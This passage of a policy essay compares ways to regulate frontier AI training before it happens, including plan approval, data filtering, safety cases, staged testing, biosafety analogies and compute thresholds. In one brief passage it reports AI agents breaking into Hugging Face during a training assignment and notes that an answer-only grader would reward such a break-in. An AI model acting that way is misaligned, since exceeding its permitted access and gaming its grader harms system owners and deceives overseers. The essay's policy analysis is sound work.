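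| Prescribed precautions | Nothing in advance | A court, afterwards | Whether the developer took the listed steps |
| Safety case | A written argument with evidence | A regulator or independent reviewer | Whether the risk is acceptably low |
| Staged training | Test results at each stage | Whoever can stop the run | A score fixed in advance |
| Compute threshold | The planned number of operations | An inspector | Above or below the limit |

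### Approving a plan

Under S. 5493, companies would submit "pre-development plans" to the new department and get its final approval before public deployment, Roll Call reported. Until the department writes its rules, the pause would apply, and a developer would only have to show that its planned training run stays below 10^25 operations.

Drug regulators already approve plans for products they know little about. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the US Food and Drug Administration its plan and the results of animal tests. It may start after 30 days unless the agency objects, for example because volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk. An AI developer could similarly submit its training plan with test results from smaller models. This evidence would be weaker than animal data, because regulators have decades of experience with how animal results carry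 over to people, and small models are a poor guide to which new abilities a larger one will have.

S. 5493's two approvals are more like the American system for nuclear reactors. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, although the commission's own advisers thought there was too little information to show that the reactor could run safely there. Unions sued, and in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the company did not have to prove the reactor safe until it applied to operate it. Justice Douglas, dissenting, warned that once the company had spent millions, there would be pressure to let it operate the reactor. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

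Douglas's warning applies to AI, since a company that has paid for a huge training run will press hard for permission to sell the result. There is also less time between the two approvals. A finished reactor does nothing until somebody loads the fuel, but a company can use a model internally, or have it stolen, on the day training ends. An approval that comes before *public* deployment is too late to prevent either. The precursor ban covers internal use, but it doesn't give the department a date to check.

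It is also unclear whether an approved plan would protect a developer whose model turned out to have a banned trait. The Constitution would probably give some protection. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned a protest leader's conviction for demonstrating "near" a courthouse because police had told the demonstrators they could protest across the street from it. A developer could likewise argue that the department had approved the run. But the department could reply that it had approved the training, not the unexpected result, so Congress should settle the point in the bill.

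### Prescribed precautions

ControlAI's British draft avoids forecasts by telling developers what to do. Section 13 requires ministers to prescribe three kinds of precaution:

- filtering out training data that could make a model much better at a precursor skill
- making sure that training does not reward the skill
- identifying and managing other abilities that are likely to carry over into it.

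A company can check all this before it knows what its model will do, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to start. The burden has to be proportionate to the risk, so a university training a small translation model should have little to do.

A company that skips a precaution commits an offence unless it has a reasonable excuse, and section 8(3) may also let the court treat the failure as recklessness. The draft has no matching rule that protects companies that comply. If a company took every precaution and its model still became much better at hacking, it would have to argue that a reasonable developer would also have gone ahead. The self-reporting scheme in section 23 would help such a company, and it must also reduce the liability of anyone who informs on another offender before coming under investigation. But the draft doesn't specify how much protection a company would get for reporting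 its own accident, such as whether it would avoid a charge or only get a smaller fine.

The second precaution depends on how a developer marks its model's work. If training included an assignment like the one that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, a marking program that checked only the answers would reward a similar break-in.

### Whether filtering works

The best test of the filtering idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology, but about as well on everything else.

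O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But 300 million tokens is a small amount of training, about 1.2 × 10^19 operations by the six-operations rule, or roughly $20 of chip time at $2.50 an hour. An attacker would find it harder to collect the text than to pay for the computers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a filtered model would withstand a well-funded team.

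The filtered models could also use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt. A model with a search engine could look up what the filter had removed, and a court would have to decide whether it then had the capability.

Later results are mixed. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering had cut a model's accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction by about a third, relative to a random-guessing baseline. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The method worked better on larger models, and the largest would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine as well as an unfiltered model.

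These experiments all filtered out factual subjects that tend to appear in recognisable documents. Three of the four skills in the British draft are harder to separate from ordinary text. Advice on breaking into computers overlaps with advice on securing them, and a model trained only on harmless code still learns how programs fail. Persuasion appears in novels, advertisements and political speeches, and business textbooks teach how to make money. A filter strict enough to remove these skills would also remove much of what makes a model useful.

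The third precaution, on abilities that carry over, is meant to deal with this. But "manage" could mean testing a programming model every month for hacking ability, or not training it to program so well. Ministers would have to choose, and their choice would determine whether Britain could have a frontier AI industry.

### A safety case before training

A safety case is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants, including before construction begins. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues at GovAI, explains how to apply the method to AI. The developer states an objective, such as keeping the risk of catastrophe below some level, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim instead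 of judging whether the whole document sounds convincing.

*Safety Cases*, a paper by Clymer and colleagues from earlier that year, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, the developer's controls would prevent one, the system can be trusted not to try, or trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Developers of today's leading models increasingly have to rely on controls because they can no longer say their models are unable to do much harm.

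Under a capability ban, a safety case helps only if it argues that the planned model will lack the banned capability, because possessing a banned system is illegal however well the company secures it. Companies well behind the frontier can make that argument by comparing the planned model with a stronger one that engineers have already tested. A company at the frontier could write an excellent safety case based on its controls, but it would be admitting that it expected to build an illegal system.

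Developers now mostly make these arguments before release rather than before training. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case before the company launches a model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels. The EU's code of practice asks companies to explain to the Commission, before they put a model on the market, why its risks are acceptable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for "commercially released" models.

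A reviewer also needs a standard for what is acceptable and a reason to be strict. A House discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and "independent verification organization", according to its *Section-by-Section Summary*. Independent reviewers could do much of the work of a small government office. But if developers choose and pay the reviewers, lenient ones will attract more business.

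Safety cases can also fail because the people preparing them already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as paperwork. They had some reason to assume this, because the Nimrod had been flying for over 30 years. A company that has raised billions of dollars to train a model may be just as sure that training it is safe before work on the safety case begins.

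### Training in stages

A regulator could instead let training begin and require tests along the way. This makes the forecasting problem much easier. In the imaginary hacking task used earlier, a model trained on 10^23 operations gives almost no warning that one trained on 10^25 will succeed half the time. If the developer tests the large model a tenth of the way through its training, it succeeds about once in 30 attempts. Halfway through, it succeeds nearly 30% of the time. (Real models may show an ability later than this, because developers often get a large part of the improvement near the end of a run.)

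A statute could turn this into a rule.

> A developer must run the test in Schedule 1 after each tenth of the planned computation. If the model succeeds in more than 10% of attempts, the developer must suspend training and notify the regulator within two days. A developer that does so commits no offence by keeping the model for 30 days.

This rule would stop the hypothetical run by the time it was 30% complete. At the prices used earlier, the developer would have spent about $5 million of a planned $17 million. Without the draft's last sentence, the developer would break a possession ban as soon as the test succeeded, and so would be safer not testing.

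But tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 10% of planned models would have a banned capability, and a test detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| Out of 1,000 models | Test flags it | Test passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Lacks it | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 models that pass, 20 (2.3%) have the capability, so a pass cuts the risk by more than three-quarters. A flag is not conclusive, since 45 of the 125 flagged models are lawful. It justifies stopping to investigate, but not a prison sentence.

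The answer depends heavily on the starting figure of 10%. If 30% of such models would have the capability, a pass leaves an 8.3% chance that this one would, and if only 1% would, the chance is 0.2%. A company and a regulator that disagree about the starting figure will still disagree after seeing the same test result.

A second test would reduce the 2.3% to about 0.5% if its errors were independent of the first test's. But more tests stop more lawful runs. With ten checkpoints, each independently giving a false alarm 5% of the time, 40% of lawful runs would be stopped at least once. A pass applies only to the model at that checkpoint, so the developer must test again after reinforcement learning, which can produce abilities that were practically absent before.

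Companies have used rules like this voluntarily. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests at every fourfold increase in effective computation, which also counts better training methods. Its warning levels left a sixfold margin before the dangerous level. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the company also promised that year to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI later made similar promises. The sponsors of S. 5493 put little trust in such promises. Casar told reporters that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported.

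Someone outside the company therefore needs the power to stop a training run. Section 29 of the British draft gives ministers that power if a precursor skill has reached, "or is approaching", a level that poses a material risk to national security. They can use it even if the company has obeyed every rule. Each order lasts up to six months, and ministers can renew it if they explain why to Parliament. But the draft doesn't require developers to send ministers test results during training, so they might not learn about the danger in time.

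### What biologists are "reasonably anticipated" to produce

Biologists also have to judge what an experiment will create before they run it. A US policy issued in May 2024 covers federally funded work that is "reasonably anticipated" to make a dangerous pathogen worse, for instance by helping it spread between people. Scientists assess their own projects, a committee at their institution checks the assessment, and the government reviews the most dangerous proposals before funding them.

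The policy defines a result as reasonably anticipated if people with the relevant expertise would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is much better than the "could lead to" in S. 5493, which sets no minimum likelihood. The policy's definition would cover a developer that saw a one-in-five chance of a banned hacking ability but not one that saw a one-in-a-million chance, though experts could still disagree about a one-in-a-hundred chance.

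Reviewers had trouble with the phrase "reasonably anticipated" before the government defined it. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the 2017 rules gave funding agencies no standard for deciding what met that description. The health department had reviewed only three projects under those rules.

The most disputed decision came even earlier, in 2016, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) considered a plan by EcoHealth Alliance, a research group working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. The government had paused funding for work that might reasonably be anticipated to make such viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIH decided that the plan fell outside the pause but required the researchers to stop and report any new virus that grew more than ten times as well as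 its parent. Some infected mice later became sicker than expected. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018 and that the data were measurements of genetic material, not of the growth of live virus. Critics such as the biologist Richard Ebright thought that NIH should have applied the pause to the plan.

That condition was a staged test with a numerical limit, yet the two sides still disagreed about whether the measurement taken was the one the rule required. NIH also depended on the researchers to report the results. An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by naming the exact test and receiving results directly from the company's computers.

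Another dispute was about the baseline. In 2022 researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The new virus killed 80% of the infected mice. Critics considered it more dangerous than Omicron, which had killed none, while the university considered it less dangerous than the early strain, which had killed them all. A company that merged two AI models could face the same dispute over whether the result was a "material improvement", unless the law specified which model to compare it with.

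On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which it defined as work that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes. A reviewer can apply this definition without predicting the outcome, by looking at what the scientists intend or have already done. But the definition doesn't cover an accidental outcome, even a foreseeable one, until it happens. The White House missed its September deadline for a new policy. In the meantime, the journal *Science* reported, NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The list of outcomes includes resistance to treatment, which tuberculosis researchers routinely study.

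Florida went further in 2023 and banned research that is "reasonably likely" to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, regardless of who funds it. Its health department can ask a court for an injunction to stop a violation. An injunction suits a law about predictions better than a prison sentence does, because if the judge predicts wrongly, the injunction only delays an experiment.

### Amodei's proposals

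Amodei's November essay proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

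The wait starts once the model exists, so testers can measure whether it is much stronger and avoid the hardest problem in this section, which is predicting that before training. The wait also limits how fast the loop can run. In the earlier example of shrinking waits, any number of generations could fit into 48 months. A mandatory 60-day wait allows at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four, however fast the research becomes.

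Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period of its own, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and other reports described. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company will wait 14 days before a new frontier model can work on the next one, and that it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, so by itself it would restrict little. It may give evaluators time to find an obvious problem, though METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic for its last assessment.

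The power to block training is closer to what S. 5493 requires, and it needs a standard for when it can be used, such as "reasonably anticipated." A court could also require the government to show its evidence, which would be hard when the company holds the best evidence. Evaluators inside the company would help if they had the access Amodei wants for them, which is similar to an employee's.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules that protect it from competitors. A large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one, but the wait would slow the leaders most, because they are the ones using very strong models to build stronger ones. Whether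 the plan favours Anthropic therefore depends on how a law separates frontier developers from everybody else.

Critics also worry about China. Parekh writes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. A rival abroad would not have to wait 90 days. Time horizons nearly double in that period at the present pace, so the wait would be a serious setback if the lead is only a few months and a modest one if it is a year. Politicians had already been divided over Amodei's September essay, although other major developers backed it, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

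### Care instead of certainty

Opponents of a ban can fairly say that each of these routes requires a developer to prove a negative. No plan, filter or safety case can show that a model will never hack into a protected network, so a regulator that insisted on certainty would never approve anything.

But the law often requires care even when nobody can guarantee safety. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when part of an underground road collapsed. British law required mine owners to keep such roads secure unless it was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal explained that an owner had to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and could leave a danger alone only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owners did not have to prove that no roof would ever fall, but they lost because they had not shown that they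 had made this comparison.

An AI developer could meet such a duty before training by recording its estimate of the risk, the precautions it considered and what each would cost. If filtering the training data adds 1% to the developer's costs and removes most of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a company that skips it has no good excuse. A company has a much stronger excuse for not preventing a hacking ability if the only way to do so is to give up the model's ability to program.

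This answers the objection, but a developer that took every reasonable precaution and got a dangerous model anyway would have done nothing wrong. Parliament could and should still order the developer to destroy the model, but could not fairly punish it for the result. A care standard also works less well as the possible harm gets worse. Mine owners could compare the price of timber with the risk to a few men. If a banned system really might disempower humanity, as the sponsors of S. 5493 fear, almost no precaution would be disproportionate, and a 2.3% risk after a successful test would be far too high. A legislature that shares that fear would have little use for a reasonable-care standard and would want to keep developers well away from the danger.

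### Falling back on compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, takes that approach. Its draft treaty, published in November 2025, aims to prevent superintelligence but mostly regulates computation. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of data would take 9 × 10^23 operations, just under the limit, while training one with 100 billion parameters on the same data would take nine times the limit.

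A developer would again know before training whether the run was legal. A prosecutor wouldn't have to explain what superintelligence is, and a model couldn't hide how long the chips ran. The limit would also cover abilities nobody has thought of.

MIRI's draft deals with some of the usual weaknesses. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of an existing model, so a company cannot avoid the rule by starting with an old one. It would restrict research into more efficient training methods and let officials lower the limits. It would also require monitoring of any group of more than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 such chips would need 18 days to do 10^22 operations and about five years to do 10^24. Someone below the monitoring limit could therefore train a small model in secret but would struggle to train a large one.

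These repairs make the proposal much more intrusive than a simple threshold. A ban on better training methods has to define the forbidden research, which raises the same difficulty as "could lead to". The limit would also stop most development of medical and scientific models that happen to be large. Any particular number is also hard to justify. S. 5493 pauses training at 10^25 operations, and S. 2938 starts testing at 10^26, although according to Congress Docket the energy secretary could propose another definition for Congress to approve. The thresholds span a factor of 100, from MIRI's to S. 2938's, mostly because their drafters disagree about how much risk to accept.

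A legislature could use compute to decide which developers must prove something, rather than to define what is forbidden. Developers below 10^24 operations might have to prove nothing, those above it might need precautions and staged tests, and those above 10^26 might need approval before they start training. If the thresholds were wrong, some developers would face too much paperwork and others too little checking. Too little checking is the dangerous error, because a better method could give a small model a banned ability without anyone noticing. The regulator would have to keep testing some finished models below the lowest threshold to learn when to lower it.
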